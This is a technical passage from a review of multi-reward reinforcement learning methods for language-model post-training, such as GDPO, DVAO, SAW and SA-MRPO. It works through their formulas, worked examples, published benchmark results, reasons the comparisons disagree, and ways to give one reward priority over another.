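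The correlation-based denominator can also come close to zero. Suppose two answers are correct and long and two are wrong and short, with a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity. The totals are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the distances from the mean are ±0.25. The correlation between the rewards is −1, so the four entries in the correlation sum cancel out and only $\varepsilon$ is left in the denominator. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.0001, the advantages would be ±2,500. Limiting the size of the gradient would make the update smaller, but this one group could still dominate it.

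Such changes can shift the overall balance between rewards if different rewards vary on different prompts. For example, giving more influence to groups where only length varies increases the pressure on length across the batch. But the effect is indirect and doesn't depend on which reward the designer values or which one the model still needs to learn.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that DVAO makes the rewards interact in a way that separate standardisation doesn't. Their Proposition 3 calculates how much a response's advantage changes when one of its rewards increases slightly:

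$$\frac{\partial \hat A_i^{\text{DVAO}}}{\partial r_{k,i}}=\frac{w_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}\left(1-\frac1G-\frac{\hat A_i^{\text{DVAO}}z_{k,i}}{G}\right).$$

The last term contains the combined advantage, so the response's other rewards affect the result. In the same calculation for GRPO, that term becomes $\hat A_i^2/G$ and the denominator becomes $\sigma_R$. GRPO's sensitivity therefore also depends on all the rewards, so DVAO did not introduce this interaction.

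### Two methods that change the balance

SAW calculates each reward's coefficient of variation over the whole batch and turns the results into shares:

$$\text{CV}_k=\frac{\text{std}_B(r_k)}{\text{mean}_B(r_k)+\delta},\qquad v_k=\frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}.$$

The constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. With GRPO, SAW multiplies the raw rewards by $v_k$ before adding them. With GDPO, it multiplies the standardised rewards by $Kv_k$, so the weights average 1 across the $K$ rewards. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, SAW increased the time per training step by less than 3%, while a method that compares the gradients of the rewards increased it by 159% to 189%.

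SA-MRPO instead measures saturation, as the position of the batch average between the reward's lowest and highest possible values:

$$s_k=\frac{\text{mean}_B(r_k)-r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min}},\qquad \tilde w_k=w_k(1-s_k)^\gamma.$$

It applies these weights to the standardised rewards and then normalises the sums over the batch, as GDPO does. The designer must supply the limits and the exponent $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0, the method is the same as GDPO, and larger values reduce the weight on saturated rewards more sharply.

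Suppose the four maths responses belong to a larger batch with an average of 0.5 for correctness and 9 for brevity, so that the saturation is 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose also that the batch standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.8, which makes the coefficients of variation 1 and 0.2. The table shows GDPO, SA-MRPO and SAW with GDPO before batch normalisation:

| Response | SAW with GRPO | GDPO | SAW with GDPO | SA-MRPO, $\gamma=1$ |
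|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, long) | −0.12 | 0.15 | 1.38 | 0.42 |
| B (correct, short) | 1.27 | 1.85 | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| C (wrong, short) | 0.35 | 0.13 | −1.29 | −0.39 |
| D (wrong, long) | −1.50 | −2.13 | −2.04 | −0.61 |

SA-MRPO and SAW with GDPO now encourage the two correct answers and discourage the two wrong ones. Both happen to give correctness five times the weight of brevity, so batch normalisation would make their advantages identical. If the batch standard deviation of brevity were 0.9 instead of 1.8, SAW would give correctness ten times the weight of brevity, while SA-MRPO's ratio would stay at five.

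SAW with GRPO still ranks the wrong short answer above the correct long one. The coefficient of variation is the same whether brevity is scored out of 1 or 10, but SAW multiplies its weight by the raw reward, which is ten times larger when brevity is scored out of 10. SAW therefore reduces the influence of brevity without removing the effect of its larger scale.

The coefficient of variation also depends on a reward's zero point. If a reward can be zero or negative, He and colleagues first subtract its theoretical minimum. Suppose a correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. After the shift, its average is 5 and its coefficient is 0.20, slightly below the 0.23 of a format reward that the model earns 95% of the time. If the lowest score in the batch were 0 and the designer subtracted that instead, the coefficient would be 0.50, above that of the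 format reward. He and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but state that the shift preserves the order of the rewards, which this example shows is not always true.

### When an advantage changes sign

In the four-response example, adapting the weights turns the wrong short answer's positive advantage into a negative one. Wang and colleagues work out when SA-MRPO does this. Consider a response with a positive standardised score on a more saturated reward (reward 1) and a negative score on a less saturated one (reward 2). If its advantage is positive with fixed weights, it changes sign exactly once as $\gamma$ increases, at

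$$\gamma^*=\frac{\ln\big(w_1z_1/(w_2|z_2|)\big)}{\ln\big((1-s_2)/(1-s_1)\big)}.$$

For the wrong short answer, brevity contributes 1.13 and correctness −1. The remaining distances from the maximum are 0.1 for brevity and 0.5 for correctness, so the two contributions cancel at $\gamma^*=\ln 1.13/\ln 5\approx 0.08$. A small exponent is enough to make the advantage negative because it was already close to zero, and batch normalisation preserves the sign.

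The result covers one response's advantage, not the whole update. Training could still make that response more likely if it shares features with other responses that the update encourages.

The rule for the weights also implies a particular aim. If SA-MRPO did not standardise the rewards, its weights would make training follow the gradient of

$$-\sum_k \frac{w_k(1-s_k)^{1+\gamma}}{1+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, this means reducing the weighted sum of squared shortfalls, so a large shortfall on one reward matters more than the same total shortfall spread over two. The correspondence is only approximate because of standardisation, but it shows that adaptive weights change the trade-off that training optimises, rather than only speeding up progress towards the designer's original goal.

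Nothing in the method guarantees that the model keeps what it has already learned. Let $g_k$ be the gradient that would raise reward $k$. With two rewards, a small step lowers the saturated reward 1, to a first approximation, if

$$\tilde w_2\,g_1\cdot g_2< -\tilde w_1\|g_1\|^2.$$

If the two gradients have the same length and a cosine similarity of −0.3, equal weights would improve both rewards, but putting only a fifth of the weight on the saturated reward would make that reward worse. Its weight would then recover as its average fell. Consistent with this trade-off, raising the exponent from 0.25 to 1 in Wang and colleagues' maths runs increased average correctness from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899.

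### Weights that accumulate

SAW and SA-MRPO calculate their weights from scratch for every batch, while the weights in *JudgePanel* carry over information from earlier in training. Qian and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to compare two answers by writing out a panel discussion and then giving a verdict. The four rewards are for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and the format. The efficiency reward ranges from −0.3 to 1, and the other three range from 0 to 1.

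Every five steps, the algorithm compares the average of reward $k$ with its target $T_k$ and updates the weight:

$$\tilde w_k=w_k\big(1+\alpha(T_k-\bar r_k)\big),\qquad w_k^{\text{new}}=0.3\,w_k+0.7\,\tilde w_k.$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the batch average. The coefficient $\alpha$ is 0.5 when the reward is below its target and 0.1 when it is above, so weights rise faster than they fall. Before the second step, the algorithm limits $\tilde w_k$ to between 3 and 10 for the verdict and between 1 and 4 for the other rewards. It applies the resulting weights to the standardised rewards, as in GDPO.

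If the verdict reward stays at 0.65 against a target of 0.95, its weight grows by 10.5% per update, rising from its initial 5 to nearly 10 in about 35 steps. While the shortfall persists, the weight keeps rising until it reaches the limit, much as a multiplier for a hard constraint grows while the model violates the constraint. Under SA-MRPO, by contrast, the weight would stay constant if the average reward did.

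The weights fall much more slowly. The format reward has a target of 0.99 and a maximum of 1, so it can exceed its target by only 0.01. Its weight can therefore fall by at most 0.07% per update, and would take at least 180 steps to go from 4 to 3.9. Qian and colleagues describe the method as moving weight from easy rewards to hard ones. With these settings, the shift comes almost entirely from raising the weights of rewards that lag behind.

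The rule also assumes that rewards have similar ranges. A shortfall of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 raises $\tilde w_k$ by 15%. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same performance gives a shortfall of 3 and raises it by 150%, unless the upper limit applies first.

Qian and colleagues argue for adapting the weights partly on the grounds that a fixed weight is wasted on a reward that doesn't vary. GDPO already largely avoids this problem, because such a reward drops out of the advantage. The stronger reason to adapt the weights is that standardisation enlarges the few remaining differences in rewards that are nearly saturated.

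### Is variance signal or noise?

DVAO treats high variance as signal and low variance as noise. Variation within a group is necessary for learning, but it doesn't show whether the differences are informative. In Ichihara and colleagues' bandit, the reward with the most variance was also the least informative, and DVAO's formula would give it roughly 80% of the total weight.

SAW relies on the related assumption that the remaining variation in a nearly mastered reward is mostly noise. He and colleagues illustrate this with a group of four responses scored on two rewards. One reward is close to its maximum and fluctuates by only 0.05, while the other contains a real difference. Standardising each reward separately enlarges the fluctuation to 1.41, close to the 1.73 for the real difference, and reverses the order of two responses.

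This concern is reasonable when a language model assigns the scores, since small differences between them may be arbitrary. It is less convincing for a rule-based check. If 15 of 16 responses have the correct format and one doesn't, the failure is real even though the variance is low. A designer could test for noise by scoring the same response several times, because an unreliable judge's scores would vary, but this would not reveal a consistent error. None of the five methods includes such a test, relying instead on means, standard deviations and correlations.

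Low variation can also mean that the model is stuck. In He and colleagues' tool-calling run with GRPO, correctness rose quickly and levelled off around step 25 to 30, before the model had learned the format. SAW shifts weight to the format as the coefficient of variation for correctness falls, on the assumption that the model has little left to learn from that reward. SA-MRPO would keep more weight on correctness if the average correctness reward had levelled off below its maximum. The better choice depends on whether the model could still improve, which neither statistic measures.

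### Room for improvement that the model cannot use

SA-MRPO measures the distance to the highest score the reward allows, which the model may be unable to reach. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the length reward is $1-(L/4000)^2$ for responses of up to 4,000 tokens, where $L$ is the length. Only an empty response could earn the full reward. If solving a problem takes at least 1,500 tokens, the best possible length reward for a correct answer is 0.86, but SA-MRPO would still count the missing 0.14 as room for improvement.

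Unsolvable problems have a similar effect on correctness. If the model can never solve 30% of the training problems, its average correctness cannot exceed 0.7. Standardisation limits the harm, because every response to an unsolvable problem fails and so correctness contributes nothing there. But unsolvable problems still raise the weight of correctness on all the other problems. The targets in *JudgePanel* carry the same risk. If the model cannot reach a verdict reward of 0.95, the weight rises to its limit and becomes fixed again.

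A reward may also remain important when its average is close to the maximum, because the remaining distance doesn't measure how much further improvement is worth. Suppose a designer gives safety a weight of 10 and brevity a weight of 1, and their averages are 0.99 and 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. SA-MRPO with an exponent of 1 multiplies each weight by the reward's distance from the maximum, which reduces the weights to 0.1 for safety and 0.5 for brevity. Brevity then has five times the weight of safety, even though the remaining 1% of unsafe responses may matter far more to the designer than shorter answers.

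### Corrupting the length reward

Wang and colleagues tested the methods with a faulty reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with rewards for correctness and length, and set the length reward to zero for 10% or 30% of responses, chosen arbitrarily. This makes the length reward look less saturated and can increase its variance, even though the responses have not become longer. It could therefore cause errors in any method that relies on either statistic.

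Without corruption, training raised correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 percentage points from a starting level of 21.35%. The table shows the difference in correctness, in percentage points, from an uncorrupted run of the same method. It also gives a rough estimate of the weight on length relative to correctness with 30% corruption, calculated from the formulas by assuming that correctness averages 32% and that nearly every response would otherwise earn the full length reward.

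| Method | Estimated relative weight of length | 10% corrupted | 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 1.0 | −0.2 | −5.9 |
| DVAO | 1.0 | −0.2 | −10.2 |
| SAW with GDPO | 0.45 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.25$ | 0.82 | −0.1 | −2.7 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ | 0.54 | 0.1 | −2.1 |

With 10% corruption, the differences are too small to show which method is better. With 30%, DVAO lost almost everything it had gained from training, while SAW and SA-MRPO kept most of their gains. Corruption raised the weight on length in both SAW and SA-MRPO, but it stayed below the weight on correctness, because correctness was still further from its maximum and had a higher coefficient of variation. The result might be different if the corrupted reward were also the harder one, since both methods would then give it more weight than GDPO does.

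DVAO may have done worse than GDPO because of how it weights prompts. When the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, their rewards differ only because of the corrupted length reward. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and have similar spreads, GDPO gives such a group advantages about 0.7 times as large as those of a group where both rewards vary, while DVAO makes them about 1.4 times as large. DVAO therefore doubles the relative influence of groups that contain only noise, compared with GDPO. Each figure for a corrupted reward comes from a single training run, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain.

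## Which method wins when they are compared?

No method wins consistently. Each method beats the alternatives in the paper that proposes it, but the ranking can change when someone else runs the same algorithms. DVAO beats GDPO by almost 29 percentage points in the DVAO paper's maths experiments, but scores 2.6 points below GDPO in a later comparison in the SA-MRPO paper.

The table lists results published after GDPO. "Summed rewards" means sum-then-normalise, and the last column is for the method each team proposes. Scores are average accuracy or the percentage of problems solved, except for summarisation, which a judge scores out of 20.

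| Source | Task and model | Training runs per method | Summed rewards | GDPO | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | maths, Qwen3 4B | not given | 39.0 | 13.4 | DVAO 42.2 |
| | maths, Qwen3 8B | not given | 46.3 | 14.7 | DVAO 47.5 |
| | tool calls, Qwen2.5 3B | not given | 51.0 | 52.7 | DVAO 56.7 |
| | tool calls, Qwen2.5 7B | not given | 58.4 | 60.1 | DVAO 63.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | code, Qwen2.5 0.5B | not given | 26.0 | 26.0 | CorrGRPO 28.1 |
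| | code, Qwen2.5 1.5B | not given | 35.6 | 35.4 | CorrGRPO 36.4 |
| | code, Qwen2.5 3B | not given | 43.3 | 43.4 | CorrGRPO 45.6 |
| | code, Qwen2.5 7B | not given | 47.3 | 48.9 | CorrGRPO 51.5 |
| He and colleagues | tool calls, Qwen2.5 1.5B | not given | 32.6 | 33.8 | SAW with GDPO 34.0 |
| | tool calls, Qwen2.5 3B | not given | 36.3 | 35.6 | SAW with GDPO 36.6 |
| | summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | not given | 18.2 | 18.8 | SAW with GDPO 19.1 |
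| Wang and colleagues | maths, Qwen2.5 3B, two rewards | 1 | – | 26.4 | SA-MRPO 27.5 |
| | maths, Qwen2.5 3B, three rewards | 1 | – | 26.9 | SA-MRPO 28.2 |
| | maths, Qwen2.5 7B, three rewards | 1 | – | 34.0 | SA-MRPO 35.7 |
| | short maths answers, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 2 or 3 | 33.2 (extra format reward) | 42.6 | SA-MRPO 49.9 |
| Joarder and colleagues | maths without reference answers, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 46.5 | 67.2 (no batch normalisation) | – |

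GDPO beats summed rewards in eight of the 13 rows that include both, loses in four and ties in one. Eight of the 13 differences are between −0.7 and 1.8 percentage points. Where Wang and colleagues repeated their training runs, the standard deviation between runs of the same method was 0.7 to 2.7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The exceptions are two very large losses for GDPO in maths and two large gains.

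### GDPO's collapse in the DVAO experiments

Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on about 17,000 maths problems. They used two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Training lasted 500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. "Summed advantages" below means normalise-then-sum without GDPO's batch normalisation.

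| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Olympiad | AMC23 | Average accuracy | Within 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.92 | 4.79 | 55.05 | 26.98 | 34.18 | 25.78 | 90.41 |
| 4B, correctness reward only | 17.91 | 10.20 | 78.92 | 42.88 | 49.62 | 39.91 | 77.84 |
| 4B, summed rewards | 14.58 | 9.38 | 78.31 | 41.18 | 51.50 | 38.99 | 96.39 |
| 4B, summed advantages | 16.25 | 9.38 | 77.65 | 41.02 | 49.47 | 38.75 | 96.23 |
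| 4B, GDPO | 2.08 | 3.75 | 30.06 | 16.56 | 14.60 | 13.41 | 97.81 |
| 4B, DVAO | 16.87 | 13.54 | 81.36 | 45.63 | 53.53 | 42.19 | 99.91 |
| 8B, untrained | 11.87 | 8.96 | 69.20 | 34.95 | 41.56 | 33.31 | 94.28 |
| 8B, correctness reward only | 29.58 | 24.58 | 87.93 | 55.57 | 65.21 | 52.57 | 63.47 |
| 8B, summed rewards | 21.04 | 16.25 | 84.97 | 49.73 | 59.33 | 46.26 | 98.71 |
| 8B, summed advantages | 20.41 | 15.62 | 84.42 | 48.52 | 58.13 | 45.42 | 98.84 |
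| 8B, GDPO | 1.67 | 0.00 | 35.07 | 9.15 | 27.56 | 14.69 | 99.99 |
| 8B, DVAO | 21.87 | 18.33 | 86.10 | 50.62 | 60.54 | 47.49 | 99.92 |

GDPO made both models much less accurate than they were before training. DVAO was the most accurate of the methods that used both rewards, but it beat summed rewards by only 3.2 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. The 8B model was even more accurate when trained on correctness alone, although over a third of its responses then exceeded the length limit.

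As described, GDPO differs from summed advantages only in its batch normalisation, which Liu and colleagues found to stabilise training. The appendix lists the same hyperparameters for every method and no other change for GDPO. Batch normalisation therefore appears to lower the 4B model's score by 25 points and the 8B model's by 31.

It is hard to see how this step could cause a collapse, since it only rescales each batch. With weights of 0.5 and two uncorrelated rewards that vary in every group, it multiplies the advantages by 1.4. If only one reward varies, and only in a tenth of the groups, the factor is 6.3. But the optimiser, AdamW, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. The step still changes how much each batch counts, because a batch with few informative groups now produces advantages as large as any other. This could make training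 noisier, but other teams' GDPO runs on maths did not collapse. Wang and colleagues used the same batch step and raised a 3B model's average accuracy from 9.8% to 26.4%.

The tool-calling results from Jiang and colleagues also make a general fault in batch normalisation unlikely:

| Training | 3B accuracy | 3B correct format | 7B accuracy | 7B correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 36.10 | 5.66 | 47.83 | 0.00 |
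| correctness reward only | 36.56 | 5.61 | 52.26 | 0.00 |
| summed rewards | 51.02 | 60.48 | 58.38 | 76.42 |
| summed advantages | 53.47 | 64.69 | 44.25 | 68.04 |
| GDPO | 52.73 | 65.88 | 60.13 | 68.12 |
| DVAO | 56.66 | 76.65 | 63.00 | 79.21 |

In tool calling, GDPO does not collapse. It scores about the same as summed advantages on the 3B model and 16 points higher on the 7B model, where summed advantages did worse than no training. If batch normalisation caused all these differences, it would have to be very harmful in maths, neutral in one tool-calling run and very helpful in the other. The differences seem more likely to come from unstable runs, an error in the code or a setting that suits some methods better than others. An unlucky seed alone is less likely to explain the maths results, because GDPO failed at both model sizes.

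Jiang and colleagues also varied the weight on accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 for the 4B maths model and the 3B tool-calling model. DVAO gave the best trade-offs, while GDPO's results varied without a clear pattern. As the weight rises, a stable method should become more accurate and comply less with the length or format requirement, both fairly smoothly, so GDPO's erratic results also suggest a lot of variation between runs.

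### The same tool-calling task in three papers

Liu et al., Jiang et al. and He et al. all trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on tool calls and tested it on the Berkeley leaderboard. Training on summed rewards improved accuracy by 7.3, 14.9 and 1.7 points respectively. GDPO scored 1.7 points higher than summed rewards in the first two papers and 0.7 points lower in the third.

Scores aren't comparable between papers. Liu and colleagues report 17.9% for the untrained 1.5B model, while He and colleagues report 31.3%. Jiang and colleagues also give three categories of task equal weight when averaging, which He and colleagues do not. A method's lead over a baseline in the same paper is therefore more informative than its score.

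SAW's lead is small on this task. Adding it to GRPO raised accuracy by 1.0 point for the 1.5B model and 0.1 points for the 3B model, and adding it to GDPO raised accuracy by 0.2 and 1.0 points respectively. The gradient-based method, which takes more than twice as long per step, came within 0.2 points of SAW when both used GDPO. He et al. averaged four evaluations of each model, which reduces measurement noise but does not show how much results would vary between training runs.

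The summarisation results also have a weakness, because Gemini 3 Flash scored the summaries for quality and conciseness both during training and, with the same rubric, in the final test on 256 Reddit posts. SAW raised the total score from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. These gains show that the models learned to score higher with Gemini, but a reader might not prefer their summaries.

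### Code with seven rewards

Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 programming problems. They gave passing every test a weight of 0.60, similarity to a reference program 0.30, running without errors 0.25, speed 0.20, and format, valid syntax and successful compilation 0.05 each. The score in the first table is the average share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

GDPO's average was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at the three smaller model sizes and 1.6 points higher at 7B. CorrGRPO had the highest average at every size, beating the better of the other two by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Some individual differences are tiny. For example, on the 228 test problems from the training dataset, the 0.5B model solved seven after training with GRPO, eight with GDPO and nine with CorrGRPO.

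CorrGRPO's advantage on those problems is much larger at 7B, where it solved 55, compared with 36 for GRPO and 37 for GDPO. CorrGRPO leaves the balance between rewards within a group unchanged, so the gain must come from the size of the updates or from how much each prompt counts. Trying several learning rates for GRPO would help separate these explanations. CorrGRPO did worse on some measures. At 7B, 80.7% of its programs ran without errors, compared with 85.5% for GRPO, and at 1.5B it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the untrained model.

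The wide range of weights may also affect the GDPO baseline. Hu and colleagues' formulas include the weights in the reward components. If they gave GDPO the rewards in this form, standardising would have cancelled the weights, and valid syntax would have counted as much as passing every test.

In tool calling, CorrGRPO was compared only with GRPO. It raised the average score from 58.3% to 61.0% for a 7B Qwen2.5 model and from 59.6% to 62.2% for a 4B Qwen3 model.

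### SA-MRPO and repeated runs

Wang and colleagues compared SA-MRPO with GDPO on five maths benchmarks in three settings. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Its largest gain was 5.0 points, on AIME with the 7B model. But the 15 comparisons come from only three pairs of training runs, so one good or bad run affects five of them. SA-MRPO also exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, although never in more than 1.7% of responses.

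A sweep of the exponent for the 3B model gives slightly stronger support. The four runs with exponents from 0.25 to 1 each averaged between 27.5% and 28.0%, compared with 26.4% for the GDPO run. On code, SA-MRPO raised the share of tests passed by 0.6 to 2.3 points on three of four benchmarks and lowered it on the fourth. Its programs crashed or failed to compile as often as GDPO's on one benchmark and more often on the other three.

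The most useful comparison is a separate experiment in which Wang and colleagues implemented several methods in the same codebase and repeated each run two or three times. They trained a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model with a reward for correctness and one for length, which paid in full up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. The comparison included GD²PO, which masks conflicting advantages, and a version of Focal Reward, another method that responds to saturation. Accuracy is the average over four maths benchmarks, with the standard deviation between runs:

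| Training | Runs | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | – | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 2 | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GD²PO | 2 | 39.5 ± 0.8 | 478 |
| DVAO | 3 | 40.0 ± 2.2 | 508 |
| GDPO | 3 | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 487 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 3 | 45.3 ± 2.7 | 574 |
| SAW with GDPO | 3 | 47.4 ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, exponent 0.75 | 2 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 856 |

SAW's 4.8-point lead over GDPO is large compared with the variation between runs, and the team that measured it did not invent SAW. This makes it the best independent evidence for an adaptive method. SA-MRPO scored 2.5 points higher than SAW, but that gap could easily be chance because there were so few runs. DVAO and GDPO had similar scores, and the gap was even smaller on problems from the training dataset's own evaluation, where DVAO got 45.2% correct and GDPO got 44.8%.

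The GRPO run also used a format reward and included a KL penalty in the reward, so its result is not a fair measure of summed rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences prevent a comparison of the advantage calculations alone.

The table also shows that the most accurate trained models wrote the longest responses, apart from GRPO. SAW and SA-MRPO reduced the weight on length as the length reward rose, and their models used about 75% more tokens than GDPO's. GDPO might do as well with a smaller fixed weight on length. At the final average rewards, SA-MRPO with an exponent of 0.75 gives length about 0.26 times the weight of correctness. Running GDPO with that fixed weight would show whether changing the weight during training helps, or whether equal weights were a poor choice for this task.

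### Evidence from runs that collapsed

Standardising each reward separately helped most clearly in the experiment by Joarder and colleagues, where the two rewards had very different scales. The result is evidence for standardising each reward, but not for batch normalisation, which their method leaves out.

However, separate standardisation did not prevent collapse by itself. The team also penalised the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the loss of randomness in the model's output. In a run without this penalty, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200, then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. The 67.2% in the first table was measured at step 280, so it probably depended on the penalty too.

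In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) calls GDPO a "per-channel idea that failed" and includes annotated logs of four GDPO runs, labelled G1 to G4. The book is organised around runs that broke, so its examples cannot show how often GDPO fails. They are a reason to monitor a GDPO run closely, but they are uncontrolled and therefore weaker evidence than a matched comparison.

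### Why the results disagree

Researchers know their own method best and have the most reason to tune it. Wang and colleagues tried several exponents for SA-MRPO and chose 0.75 as a compromise, while GDPO had fixed equal weights. This gave them more chances to find a good setting for SA-MRPO, even if they didn't intend to favour it.

Group size may explain part of DVAO's change in rank. Jiang and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt and warned that DVAO's variance estimates might become noisy with four or fewer. Wang and colleagues used four, so their test is relevant to teams that can only run small groups, but it is not a replication of the original result.

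The studies also use different reward ranges. Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used only rewards between 0 and 1 in their maths runs, which removes much of the problem that GDPO is meant to solve. Jiang and colleagues also rescaled the tool-calling rewards to this range, whereas He and colleagues kept a correctness reward from −3 to 3.

The same length limit can be harder for some models to meet than for others. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, most AIME responses initially exceeded 4,000 tokens, so the models had to learn to shorten them. The Qwen3 base models started with training responses of about 800 tokens and kept at least 90% of their benchmark answers within the same limit, so they earned nearly the full length reward from the start. The maximum response length also matters. A model that must stop at 4,096 tokens can exceed a 4,000-token limit by at most 96 tokens,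 and it loses the correctness reward if it has not reached an answer by then.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use the same code, data, rewards and KL penalty for every method, and change one part of the advantage calculation at a time. To explain GDPO's results, it would compare summing rewards with summing advantages, each with and without batch normalisation. It would also cover small and large groups, and rewards with similar and very different ranges.

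Every method should get the same tuning effort, including a sweep of reward weights and learning rates. Researchers could then compare accuracy at equal response length, or plot the full trade-off between accuracy and length. Comparing methods at equal weights is not enough, because the same weights give length a different influence in each method.

Small differences also need more runs than any of these papers used. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two methods with $n$ runs each has a standard error of

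$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With two runs per method, the uncertainty in the difference between methods is 2 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be chance. Eight runs per method reduce the uncertainty to 1 point, which makes a 2-point lead reasonably convincing. Researchers should decide in advance which checkpoint to test and also report results from later checkpoints, because a method that looks best at its peak may collapse soon afterwards.

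A comparison should include at least one measure of success that was not used in training. For maths, accuracy on new problems with known answers is suitable, since correctness is the goal. For summaries or conversation, human readers or an independent judge should compare the outputs without knowing which method produced them. Ideally, a team with no method of its own in the comparison would run the test.

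## How can one reward be given priority over another?

Designers rarely want all rewards to have equal influence. Someone training a maths model usually cares more about whether answers are correct than whether they are short. In the group of four responses to a maths problem, normalising each reward separately gave the correct long answer an advantage of 0.15 and the wrong short one 0.13, so training would encourage both almost equally.

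A designer can express priority through weights, conditions or constraints. A weight sets how much of one reward to trade for another, such as how much accuracy to give up for shorter answers. A condition puts one reward first, so that brevity is rewarded only if the answer is correct. A constraint sets a required level, such as at most 1% harmful responses, and the algorithm then searches for the weight that achieves it.

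### Lowering the weight on length

Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with different weights on the length reward, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They used the same maths problems and 4,000-token limit as in their main experiment. The table shows the results on AIME. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% there and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses.

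| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the length reward's weight hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, fewer than 5% did. Accuracy changed slightly more, rising by about a point with GRPO each time the weight was reduced, although each figure comes from a single run. Liu and colleagues conclude that only a very small weight can make up for how much easier the length reward is to earn.

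A short calculation suggests why moderate changes do so little. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p_{\text{long}}$ if it exceeds the limit and $p_{\text{short}}$ if it doesn't. With summed rewards and a length weight of $w$, a long response earns $p_{\text{long}}$ on average and a short one earns $p_{\text{short}}+w$. Shortening therefore pays whenever

$$p_{\text{long}}-p_{\text{short}}<w.$$

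When the length reward has a weight of 1, shortening a response almost always increases the expected total reward, because the extra tokens in a long response cannot raise the probability of success by more than 1. At a weight of 0.5, a long response has the higher expected reward only if the extra tokens raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, which probably happens on few problems. This calculation ignores standardisation, which changes the effective weight under GDPO.

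### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Some attainable trade-offs are not the best choice at any weight. Suppose a model can answer in three styles:

| Style | Share correct | Brevity, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full working | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Brief outline | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Answer only | 0.30 | 0.90 |

With a weight of 1 on correctness, the outline has a higher total than full working only if the brevity weight is above 0.875, and a higher total than the bare answer only if it is below 0.625. No weight meets both conditions. Full working has the highest total below 0.75 and the bare answer has the highest total above it, so a designer who adjusts the weight would see the model switch directly between full working and the bare answer.

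A model could also alternate between the extremes, giving full working half the time and a bare answer the other half. It would then average 0.60 for correctness and 0.50 for brevity, slightly better than the outline. But this mixture is optimal only at a weight of exactly 0.75, where every mixture of the two styles has the same total. Users may also prefer a reasonably short answer every time. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) note that the existing guarantees that a weighted sum can reach every trade-off rely on strong assumptions about randomness.

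Other ways of combining rewards can select the outline. Tchebycheff scalarisation, for example, scores a policy by the largest gap between a reward and its target. If both targets are 1, this gap is 0.9 for full working, 0.7 for the bare answer and 0.5 for the outline, so the outline is best.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A conditioned reward depends on another reward reaching a threshold $t$:

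$$\tilde r_k=h\,r_k.$$

The factor $h$ is 1 when the other reward, $r_l$, is at least $t$, and 0 when it is lower. In the four-response example, $r_k$ is brevity, $r_l$ is correctness and $t$ is 1. The two wrong answers now score 0 for brevity, which gives these advantages before any batch normalisation:

| Response | Conditioned brevity | Normalise-then-sum | Sum-then-normalise |
|---|---|---|---|
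| A (correct, long) | 2 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| B (correct, short) | 8 | 2.68 | 1.63 |
| C (wrong, short) | 0 | −1.76 | −0.82 |
| D (wrong, long) | 0 | −1.76 | −0.82 |

Both methods now discourage the wrong short answer. Correct answers rank above wrong ones in every group for any positive weights, as long as brevity scores cannot be negative. Separate normalisation also clearly encourages the correct long answer, while sum-then-normalise neither encourages nor discourages it because its total equals the group's average.

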